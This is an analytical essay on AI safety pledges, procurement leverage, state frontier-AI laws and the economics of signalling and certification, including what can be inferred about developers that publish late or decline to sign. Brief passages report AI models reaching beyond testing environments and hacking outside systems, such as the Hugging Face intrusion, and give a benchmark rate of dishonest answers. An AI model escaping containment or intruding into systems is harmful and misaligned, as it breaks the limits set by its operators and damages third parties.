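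The president can set AI requirements for federal contractors by issuing an order, which the budget office turns into guidance and agencies then write into contracts. This has already happened with an order against "woke AI". The Department of Energy now treats compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as material to winning a contract and getting paid, and it tells its officials to warn contractors that a breach may end the contract. A later order could do the same with safety testing.

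An agency needs no new rule to prefer suppliers that have gone through the government's review. It can make participation a minimum requirement or give credit for it when comparing bids. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and awards 5 points for taking part. A developer that stays out may still bid, and officials can truthfully call the review optional. But if the best bids usually finish within 3 or 4 points of each other, that developer will almost never win. The agency could also award points for signing the September 2026 White House accord.

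Informal terms are the hardest to see and to challenge because they are scattered over thousands of contracts. They are also where inference is hardest to separate from leverage. Few agencies have the staff or the secret information to judge a model's hacking abilities. A purchasing official who can't assess a model will be tempted to rely on whether its developer took part. The official may believe that participants are safer, or may only want a document to defend the choice if the model causes a disaster.

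When the NSA director designates a model as covered, it means the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Neither the designation nor the review shows that the developer has made the model safe, so a buyer would be wrong to treat either as a seal of approval.

The pressure can reach companies that never deal with the government. A contractor building software for an agency may use another developer's model, but the contractor must certify that the whole product meets the contract's terms. If that certification is false, the contractor may be liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The contractor will therefore demand matching promises from the developer, perhaps covering incident reports, audits and data handling. The Energy Department's clause goes further and applies to subcontractors at every level.

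### How FedRAMP and CMMC became requirements

Tillipman supports the prediction with two computer security programmes. One is FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use. It began with a 2011 memo from the White House budget office that gave agencies a common way to check that a cloud service was secure, so that each didn't have to repeat the work. Companies soon needed approval in practice to sell cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022.

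The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Pentagon programme for defence contractors, took longer. A 2010 executive order created common rules for handling information that is sensitive but not classified, and the Pentagon later built a certification scheme on them. Contractors fought the scheme for years and succeeded in narrowing and delaying it. Since November 2025, a standard contract clause has let the Pentagon require a particular level of certification before it awards a contract.

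Both programmes worked mainly through leverage. An agency could not accept an uncertified supplier even if it was convinced that the supplier's systems were secure. Inference played some part at the start, because officials created the programmes when they couldn't judge suppliers themselves. Once certification was required, their opinion of a particular supplier no longer mattered.

These examples make Tillipman's forecast credible, but they don't show how likely it is. She chose two programmes that became requirements, and a fair estimate would also have to include programmes that stayed optional or faded away. Both of her programmes also protect the government's own information, which gives it an obvious reason to require them as a buyer. It has a less direct reason to require a test of whether a model could help someone attack a third party.

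A cloud company could also read FedRAMP's requirements and work out what it had to fix, while an AI developer can't see the threshold its model must stay under. Tillipman accepts that the test questions should be secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. She proposes that CAISI publish the testing method and let accredited outsiders do much of the testing, with the NSA contributing the classified details separately. Buyers would then learn more from a company's participation, and a company that refused would have fewer good excuses.

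Contractors rarely refused to sell to the government over CMMC. They lobbied, commented and sued over the terms while continuing to bid, much as the AI industry got the review window cut from 90 days to 30 and then welcomed the order. This suggests that companies with such a powerful customer resist by contesting the terms, so someone who counts only outright refusals may overestimate how willingly companies take part.

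### Three states make safety frameworks compulsory

Several states have replaced this kind of pressure with a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

Two other provisions address gaps in voluntary publication. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, so the promises in the document now carry some legal risk. It may still remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal. Readers should at least know that something is missing, which readers of a voluntary framework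 may not.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal whether a developer follows its framework.

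Under these laws, the state can fine a large developer for having no framework, whatever the framework would have revealed, so enforcement doesn't depend on inference or on leverage over an optional practice. New York's fine for a first violation is small, at no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, compared with up to 3% under the EU's Act. But a company that could once say it had chosen not to publish a framework would now have to admit to breaking the law, which is much harder to explain to customers and investors.

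The laws also change what readers can infer from a published framework. When publication was voluntary, publishing one was at least some evidence that a company took safety seriously. Now large developers have to publish one even if they don't, so readers need to look at the contents and at any audit. Companies below the revenue threshold can still choose not to publish, but their silence remains weak evidence that they neglect safety, because writing a framework takes a larger share of a small company's resources.

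The state publication duties may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. If Congress overrode the duties without replacing them, a large developer could again legally withhold its safety framework, and the public would have to decide what to infer from that.

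## What happened to developers that did not sign or publish

Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025 without the safety report readers had come to expect. In autumn 2026, several large developers each left at least one pledge unsigned. No law required them to publish or sign at the time, so any punishment had to come from customers, staff, investors or officials.

### Google's late model card

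Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had signed the Seoul commitments and the 2023 White House commitments, which call for a public report on each significant new release, so its critics were accusing it of breaking its commitments rather than opting out.

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But Google opened the model to free users within days of launch, and Google itself had chosen the label that determined whether its promise applied.

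Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, and added more detailed results on 28 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, called the first version "meager" and saw signs of a race to the bottom. On 29 August, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping those promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute was one of its outside testers. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

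According to Google's technical report, the model had not reached any of the danger levels in the company's safety framework, although it had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. If that is accurate, anyone who assumed in early April that Google was hiding a dangerous model was wrong. Google's fault may only have been releasing the model before it finished the paperwork.

The delay did not visibly hurt Google's business. Its Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million in October. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 with a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities. The criticism may have helped, but the parliamentarians' letter can't have prompted Google to publish the missing results, because Google had published them four months before the letter.

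### xAI's late framework and the release of Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It produced an eight-page draft in time, but the draft applied only to future models, and xAI said it would revise the document within three months. That deadline passed on 10 May without a new version. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, drew attention to the lapse, and xAI gave no public reason for it.

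On 9 July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, a day after the existing version of Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless".

Both critics worked for rivals that stood to gain from the criticism and had imperfect records themselves. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Marks conceded that the other big developers had failings too. But anyone could confirm the central complaint by looking for the report, so the critics' motives mattered less than if the complaint had rested on inside knowledge.

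Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He probably meant to reassure people, but his response removed one innocent explanation for xAI's silence, since the company evidently had results and was withholding them.

xAI published a finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline for the framework and 42 days after the model's release. The card put Grok 4's rate of dishonest answers on one benchmark at 43%. The framework set the acceptable limit for that benchmark at 50%. Since both documents came out on the same day, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had chosen the limit before or after it saw the result.

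It is also unclear whether criticism made xAI publish in August, since regulation would explain the timing too. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which commits developers to writing a framework.

On 14 July, five days after the release of Grok 4, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI had not yet published anything about Grok 4's safety, but it could earn as much as a company that had published a long report. The Pentagon had plenty of leverage as a gatekeeper but chose not to use it.

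### The White House accord of September 2026

Reports give two names for the pledge that six companies signed on 29 September. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and links to the document that President Trump posted online. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first name is better supported. Both reports list the same six signatories and four safety measures, so this is almost certainly one pledge, and anyone counting a company's commitments should count it once.

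The accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stan reports that Zuckerberg discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before the White House lunch, and then circulated a draft beforehand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support among the guests. Microsoft and Amazon probably had only a few days to study a text written by a competitor, and a cautious legal department might well have balked at signing it.

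Signing required little change from the six companies because, as Deutscher notes, they had already adopted several of the practices, including controls on what their models can do. If Microsoft and Amazon have similar controls, they could hardly object that signing is too burdensome. But a careless developer could also easily sign a pledge that requires so little change.

Neither company appears to have explained its absence publicly. Amazon's reason may have been mundane. Jeff Bezos, who attended the lunch, stepped down as its chief executive in 2021 and may not have been the right person to commit the company. That can't explain Microsoft's absence, because Satya Nadella runs Microsoft. Microsoft wasn't avoiding outside scrutiny in general either, since in May it had agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate early versions of its models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft,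 xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Some journalists treated the missing names as news. Stan's headline singled out Microsoft and Amazon, and Hindustan Times ran *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). The word "only" suggests many refusals, but many of the people at such a lunch have no frontier model to make promises about. The guest count in Stanciuc (2026), *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, therefore doesn't show how many developers refused. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, appears in a photograph of the lunch in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. AMD didn't sign, although its rival Nvidia did, and nobody seems to have held this against AMD.

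Three other reporters, Mascellino, Deutscher and Basu (2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), listed the signatories without mentioning that Microsoft and Amazon were absent. Suspicion can't do a company much damage if half the audience doesn't notice that it didn't sign.

The signatories' own records also gave reason not to judge companies by their signatures. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond testing environments, as Mascellino recounts. Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By that evening OpenAI had signed and Microsoft had not, so anyone judging by signatures alone would have trusted OpenAI more.

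Microsoft and Amazon lost some influence by staying out. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. If the accord's measures later become law, Microsoft and Amazon may have to follow rules that their competitors helped to write.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after the six signatories met its AI task force, which is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out (SpaceX appears there in place of xAI, which it bought in February 2026):

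| What each signatory has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put basic in-house standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

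In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. Without a known penalty, the difference between binding and voluntary may not matter much.

The dates will make some failures easier to see. From January, a journalist can ask each signatory to name its auditor, and any company that has not hired one will have missed the date. Other failures will stay hidden, because the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work and promised only to "aim" for a board meeting.

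The deadlines also put signatories at a risk that hold-outs don't face. If neither Meta nor Amazon has an auditor on 1 January, their models will be equally unaudited, but only Meta will have broken a promise. A developer that doubts it can meet a deadline has a legitimate reason not to commit to it, and a system that punishes missing signatures more than missing auditors would push that developer to make a promise it might not keep.

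### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is more demanding than the White House accord. The full text on Government.nl, where it is called the Paris Declaration, commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They must be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The parties also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, and to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. In Washington, by contrast, Trump had praised the companies for policing themselves.

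Even so, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth, as Stanciuc reports, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Amazon did not sign, and none of them appears to have given a reason. About 50 people took part in the discussions, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It is unclear whether all five absent companies had the chance to sign. President Macron's announcement does not clarify this, because he wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part. Sources also differ on which governments signed: Stanciuc counted six, while the Dutch government lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

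Politics, the most obvious explanation, fits some absentees better than others. The US administration prefers self-regulation, and an American company could have worried about endorsing foreign oversight that its own government had declined to endorse. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American, and they signed. Meta's absence in Paris was consistent with its earlier refusal of the EU's code of practice. Google had signed that code in full, so its objection, if it had one, can't have been to European oversight as such.

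Another possible reason is that a developer can't shut down a model once other people have downloaded it. This would have been a serious problem for Meta, which has released many downloadable models. The drafters addressed it by limiting the promise to models within the developer's control, and acknowledged the benefits of open development. Mistral, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which all publish or host downloadable models, signed.

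The text allows the modest inference that a company that accepted self-policing in September but did not join a promise of government oversight in November may prefer to avoid outside scrutiny. This would be useful to know about Meta or xAI if either confirmed that it had been invited and had declined. Even then, it would only indicate what kind of regulation the company prefers, since a company can dislike oversight without being careless.

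As with the White House accord, no customer or government has visibly punished the companies that did not sign. Two of them, Google and Nvidia, signed a different international pledge less than a month later.

### The Dumfries House Principles

That pledge grew out of a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III invited AI developers and others. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British–American relations, drafted ten principles over about two months. According to LaCasse, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

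Under the principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep them under human control. Other principles concern the environment, fairness, prudence and human dignity. It is unclear whether any of the principles bind the companies.

LaCasse names five signatories as examples, so Meta, Amazon and xAI may have signed as well. A missing signature would be very weak evidence about a developer's safety, since almost any developer would say that it wants its models to be safe and honest. A company might not have signed because it disliked the environmental principle or never saw the text.

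### What the pattern of signatures says about safety

The table below compares the three pledges with pre-release testing by the US government, which reveals more about a model. The last column covers the testing agreements the Commerce Department had announced by May 2026. "Not named" means that LaCasse doesn't mention the company, which may still have signed.

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles | Announced US testing agreement |
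|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | no | yes | no |
| xAI | yes | no | not named | yes |
| Meta | yes | no | not named | no |
| Microsoft | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon | no | no | not named | no |
| Mistral | no | yes | not named | no |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | no | no | not named | no |

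If refusing a pledge were a good sign that a developer is unsafe, the same developers should keep refusing. In the earlier example, 20% of developers are unsafe, and half of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones refuse. A developer that refused one pledge would then refuse the next about 37% of the time, compared with about 10% for a developer that signed the first.

The eight American companies don't fit that pattern. Four of the six that signed in Washington stayed out in Paris, as did one of the two that hadn't signed in Washington, so refusing the first pledge did not predict refusing the second. The figures don't support a strong connection between the two refusals, but eight companies are too few to rule out a weak one. If Microsoft had stayed out of both pledges, the companies that refused the first would have been slightly more likely to refuse the second.

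The number of companies that stay out also puts a ceiling on how suspicious anyone should be. The numerator in Bayes' formula, the share of all developers that are unsafe and stay out, can't be larger than the share that are unsafe in total, so

P(unsafe | out) ≤ share of developers that are unsafe / share of developers that stay out

Five of the eight developers (62.5%) stayed out in Paris. If an observer thinks 20% of such developers are unsafe, the probability that a given Paris absentee is unsafe is at most 0.2/0.625, or 32%, and it reaches that only if every unsafe developer stayed out. Two of the eight didn't sign the White House accord, so the maximum there is 80%, which makes a strong inference arithmetically possible. But that inference holds only if nearly all unsafe developers refused a pledge that demanded little of them and carried no penalty, which is hard to believe.

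The upper limit is higher for an observer who starts out more pessimistic. Someone who thinks half of the eight are unsafe could put the probability that a Paris absentee is unsafe as high as 80%, but most of that figure comes from the initial pessimism rather than the missing signature.

The testing column makes signatures look like an even less reliable sign of safety. Microsoft didn't sign in Washington but had agreed to let the government examine its models before release. Meta wrote the first draft of the accord but was not among the companies with an announced testing agreement. A buyer who cared about safety would learn more from the testing agreements than from the accord, and would rank Microsoft above Meta.

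Scorecard grades don't support the inference either. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that signed in both capitals, have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, but Mistral, which also signed in Paris, has the lowest.

Which companies signed was more closely related to who organised each text than to the companies' safety. An American executive drafted the Washington text, and only American companies signed it. The French president hosted the Paris meeting, where Mistral and several other European companies signed. A missing signature may often mean that a company was not at the meeting.

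### Chinese and open-weight developers

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord or appears on the published lists for Paris. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes the accord as an agreement among leaders of six American companies and reports that the president rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, so it would be odd to blame DeepSeek for not joining.

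If a pledge is closed to Chinese companies, neither safe nor unsafe ones can sign it, so observers cannot infer anything about a Chinese company's safety from its absence. An observer who forgets this could easily take the missing signatures as evidence that Chinese developers are less safe, when the organisers did not let them sign.

Chinese developers have signed commitments that were open to them. Z.ai joined the Seoul commitments and was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it still had none in summer 2026. That is a better reason to question Z.ai than its absence from Washington, because the company had agreed to publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud haven't published frameworks either, but they didn't break the Seoul commitments because they never signed them.

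Some voluntary practices don't suit developers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that examines a closed model for 30 days can still ask the company to change it after release. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall them or shut the model down, so testing before release matters more. Users can also remove the safeguards, a risk the Paris signatories acknowledged but made no specific promise about.

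Outsiders can also test open models themselves. If a developer releases one without a safety report, a university laboratory can download it and run the missing tests. The developer's silence is then weaker evidence that it is hiding something, since it may reasonably expect others to publish results. Outside testing doesn't excuse a developer that skipped its own tests, because the model is already on thousands of computers by the time the laboratory finds a problem.

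Some of the Paris signatories had less at stake than the companies that didn't sign. Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, while most of the text concerns models that might aid cyberattacks or help someone build a weapon. Signing requires little of such companies and brings them good publicity. Their names make the list longer and Google's absence more conspicuous, but their signing is weak evidence of how a developer of frontier language models should behave.

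### Lost customers, staff and investment

There is no good public evidence that any of these developers lost customers, employees or investors because it published late or declined to sign.

xAI is the likeliest place to find some, because it had the longest delay and the harshest critics. Yet it won its Pentagon contract during the delay and raised $20 billion in January 2026. One of its founders, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. His interest in safety makes the departure suggestive, but he praised the company as he left and did not mention the missing report.

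It is too early to tell whether Microsoft and Amazon lost business. Their refusal in Washington was barely two months old in early December, and large customers sign contracts for years at a time. Some losses would never become public. A hospital that drops a supplier from its shortlist over a missing model card is unlikely to announce it, and the supplier may not know why it lost. A study could compare the bids that developers won before and after a well-publicised refusal, but only the buyers have the records.

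The consequences that became public followed from what models did. OpenAI signed in both Washington and Paris but still faces a class action over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a computer fraud law. According to Basu, Altman delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Even this did not scare off investors, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

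Anthropic suffered the worst commercial setback of 2026, although it, like OpenAI, had signed all three pledges and agreed to government testing. The government forced it to withdraw its two best models for 19 days and tried to stop federal agencies from using its products. A developer deciding whether to sign the next pledge would find little reason in these cases to fear its customers, but good reason to fear the government whether or not it signed.

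## How penalising refusal produces hollow compliance

If developers were penalised for refusing a pledge, more would sign, but observers could learn less from each signature. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973 with an example from the job market. A degree can show employers which applicants are able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people and the extra pay isn't enough to make a degree worthwhile for them.

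Suppose that honouring a safety pledge costs a safe developer 1, because it already does most of what the pledge asks, and an unsafe developer 4, because it would have to hire testers and delay releases. If signing brings a reputational gain of 2, the safe developer comes out ahead by 1 and signs. The unsafe one would lose 2, so it stays out, and the signature separates them. If the gain rises to 5, both come out ahead and both sign, so customers can't tell them apart. A signature is informative only when

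cost to a safe developer < gain from signing < cost to an unsafe developer

Stahl and Strausz apply the same condition to the price of a quality certificate, which must be low enough for good sellers to pay and high enough to deter bad ones. Pressure on hold-outs can therefore be too strong as well as too weak.

### Signing without complying

An unsafe developer that signs because the gain is 5 might then honour the pledge. Customers would lose a way of telling developers apart, but the developer would become safer, which matters more. Participation becomes hollow when a developer can sign and then ignore the pledge. Its expected loss from signing then falls from 4 to the penalty for a breach multiplied by the chance that someone notices. If the penalty is 10 and outsiders notice one breach in twenty, the expected loss is 0.5.

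| Gain from signing | Expected penalty for a breach | Best choice for the unsafe developer | What it gains overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | sign and ignore the pledge | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | stay out | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | sign and ignore the pledge | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | sign and comply | 1 |

With an expected penalty of 0.5, even a small gain attracts unsafe developers. A gain of 0.8 would attract only them, because a safe developer that meant to keep its word would still lose 1 by doing so.

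With an expected penalty of 3, raising the gain from 2 to 5 leads a developer that openly refused to sign and then break its promise. Raising the penalty to 6 makes the same developer comply. Whether pressure to join does harm or good therefore depends on the expected penalty for joining and then doing nothing.

The table assumes a fixed gain from joining, which fits a gatekeeper's rule, such as a buyer dealing only with signatories. A gain that comes from reputation alone shrinks as unsafe developers join. Suppose that 80 of 100 developers are safe and all of them join, that joining costs each of the 20 unsafe developers 4, and that audiences value a safe developer at 4.5 more than an unsafe one. The first unsafe developers to join gain almost 4.5. If all 20 joined, only 80% of participants would be safe and the gain would be 3.6, less than the cost. Ten join and ten stay out, because the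 gain is exactly 4 when 80 of 90 participants are safe. If a buyer's rule made joining worth 4.5 to every signatory, all 20 would join. Such a rule is therefore more likely than suspicion of non-signatories to fill a pledge with unsafe developers.

### What a signature reveals when almost everyone signs

Bayes' theorem also gives the chance that a participant is safe. As before, u is the share of developers that are unsafe, and unsafe and safe developers stay out at rates a and b:

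P(safe | in) = (1 − u)(1 − b) / [(1 − u)(1 − b) + u(1 − a)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers are unsafe, and heavy pressure has brought in nearly everyone, so that only 5% of unsafe developers and 1% of safe ones still refuse. Then 190 unsafe developers and 792 safe ones sign. The probability that a participant is safe is 792 in 982, or about 81%, barely higher than the 80% for developers as a whole.

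Refusal would still look bad, since 10 of the 18 hold-outs (56%) are unsafe. But an inspector who investigated every hold-out would find only 10 of the 200 unsafe developers, compared with 100 in the earlier example, where half of the unsafe developers and 5% of the safe ones refused. The 90 unsafe developers who no longer refuse can now show customers that they signed.

### Why a right to silence might help the innocent

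Criminal lawyers have argued about a similar problem for two centuries. Opponents of the right to silence, from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham onwards, say that only the guilty need it, because an innocent suspect is eager to explain. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, agree that the suspects who use the right are mostly guilty, but argue that innocent suspects benefit when guilty ones stay silent.

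A guilty suspect can confess, stay silent or lie. A lie may lead the police to suspect someone else, but if they disprove it, the prosecution can use it as evidence. Silence is often safer if the jury is not allowed to hold it against him, but if the jury can treat it as a sign of guilt, he has more reason to lie. Jurors know this, so they give less weight to any alibi that nobody can confirm. This harms innocent suspects who tell the truth but have no proof, such as someone who spent the evening at home alone.

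Suppose 50 of 100 suspects are innocent, and none of the 100 can prove where they were. With a right to silence, 40 of the guilty say nothing and 10 invent an alibi, so 50 of the 60 alibis the jury hears are true (83%). If silence counts against a suspect and all 50 guilty suspects lie, only half the alibis are true. The innocent suspects say the same thing in both cases, but jurors have much less reason to believe them in the second.

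A careful developer is in the same position when outsiders can't check its claims. Even if it does limit which staff can access its model weights, its promise to do so persuades nobody once careless rivals have made the same promise to avoid suspicion.

Bibas (2003), a former federal prosecutor, criticises the theory in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*. He points out that 80% to 90% of American suspects talk to the police despite their right to silence. About 46% deny guilt, nearly four times as many as stay silent. Unless the police are questioning huge numbers of innocent people, many guilty suspects already lie, and the right does little to separate them from the innocent. Bibas also argues that because only about 6% of felony defendants go to trial, most suspects care less about what a jury might infer than about diverting suspicion or earning a lighter sentence. Stein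 (2008) replied to critics in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, defending the theory on empirical and methodological grounds.

Bibas's objection also applies to AI. Even if refusing a pledge had no consequences, some careless developers would sign for the publicity. Tolerating refusal can keep developers honest only if they would rather refuse than lie.

Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, drops the assumption that innocent suspects always want to speak. Some stay silent because they fear that their memory is faulty or that a witness will wrongly contradict them, and the right protects them directly. Leshem also points out that a jury that has to ignore silence discards information, which makes its verdicts less accurate overall. Courts accept the lower accuracy because they consider a wrongful conviction especially bad. A hospital choosing an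 AI supplier has no duty to ignore silence, and American law allows adverse inferences from silence outside criminal cases. If a careless developer could cause a disaster, buyers may reasonably care more about avoiding that developer than about being fair to a safe one.

A right to silence also has to be believable. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial*, a 2005 working paper, concludes that the right affects how often suspects stay silent only if they are completely confident that courts will respect it. Otherwise, guilty suspects still prefer to claim innocence. The American order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement, but a developer that expects officials to remember who refused has little reason to rely on the disclaimer.

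### What happened when England penalised silence

In 1994 the British Parliament allowed courts in England and Wales to draw adverse inferences, in some circumstances, from a suspect's silence under police questioning. The Home Office studied the effects. Bucke, Street and Brown, in *Right of Silence*, examined interviews with 1,227 suspects, and Seidmann and Stein compared the results with those of an earlier study of 1,785 suspects at the same police stations:

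| Suspects who | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| answered no questions | 10% | 6% |
| refused some questions | 13% | 10% |

The share who refused to answer at least some questions therefore fell from 23% to 16%, but the share who confessed did not change significantly. Some officers said the new answers increased "the flannel factor", flannel being British slang for evasive talk.

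This is what Seidmann and Stein would expect if penalising silence makes guilty suspects lie instead of confess. Seidmann (2005) developed the theory into a formal model in *The Effects of a Right to Silence* and concluded that the best data rejected the model's competitors but not the model itself.

The figures still don't show that anyone lied. Innocent suspects who would once have kept quiet may have started telling the truth, which would also leave the confession rate unchanged. Lawyers changed their advice and, according to Bucke and colleagues, obtained more information about the case before interviews, which may have made their clients more willing to talk. Silence had probably been growing more common before 1994, so the comparison may understate how much the law reduced it. The study is good evidence that people talk more when silence is penalised, but weaker evidence about whether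 what they say is false.

Seidmann and Stein think their theory explains why American suspects have no right to refuse a blood sample. A suspect can invent an alibi but can't change how much alcohol is in his blood. Likewise, pressure on AI developers is more useful when it gets them to accept an outside test than when it gets them to sign a pledge.

### A certificate that everyone buys and nobody learns from

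Requiring an outside certificate instead of a promise may not solve the problem, because a certifier has interests too. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, a 1999 paper by Alessandro Lizzeri, shows that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose now that only one certifier can measure the safety scores of the same ten developers, which run from 1 to 10. It charges 4.4, gives a certificate to any developer that pays, and publishes no scores. If all ten pay, customers value a certified developer at the average, 5.5, so each developer keeps 1.1 after the fee. Customers would assume that a developer without a certificate was the worst and value it at 1. All ten therefore pay, including the one that scored 10, and customers learn nothing about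 any of them from the certificate.

The certifier collects 44. If it published every score, it could collect only about 15, by charging just under 2.5, which the six best developers would pay. The others would not buy a certificate because it would reveal their lower scores.

The certifier earns this money because customers think the worst of any developer without a certificate. If they valued an uncertified developer at 4 instead of 1, nobody would pay more than 1.5 for the certificate. Campaigners who teach the public to distrust uncertified companies may therefore enrich a certifier that checks very little.

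Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A second certifier could offer to publish the real score of the developer at 10, and that developer would pay more than 4.4 for it. Once the best developers leave the first certifier, the average score among those with the empty certificate falls, which gives the next-best a reason to leave too.

But developers may also use competition to find an easier examiner. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. They suggest that a public authority could improve matters by raising the pass standard. The White House accord leaves each developer to hire its own auditor, so the result will depend on whether anyone sets a common audit standard.

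A government that organises a pledge charges no fee, but it has a similar incentive. A long list of famous signatories brings good publicity, and the easiest way to get one is to write a pledge that every developer can sign without changing its practices.

### How companies kept their White House promises

The most detailed evidence on AI signatories comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Four researchers scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, agreeing about 76% of the time, and all four settled the disagreements.

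The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies had signed, so a customer who checked only for a signature would have treated OpenAI and Apple alike.

The results for individual promises look much like hollow compliance. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven got credit for belonging to a forum that actually shared information about risks. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only two showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitment listed.

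Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full scores because they made no models that generate either.

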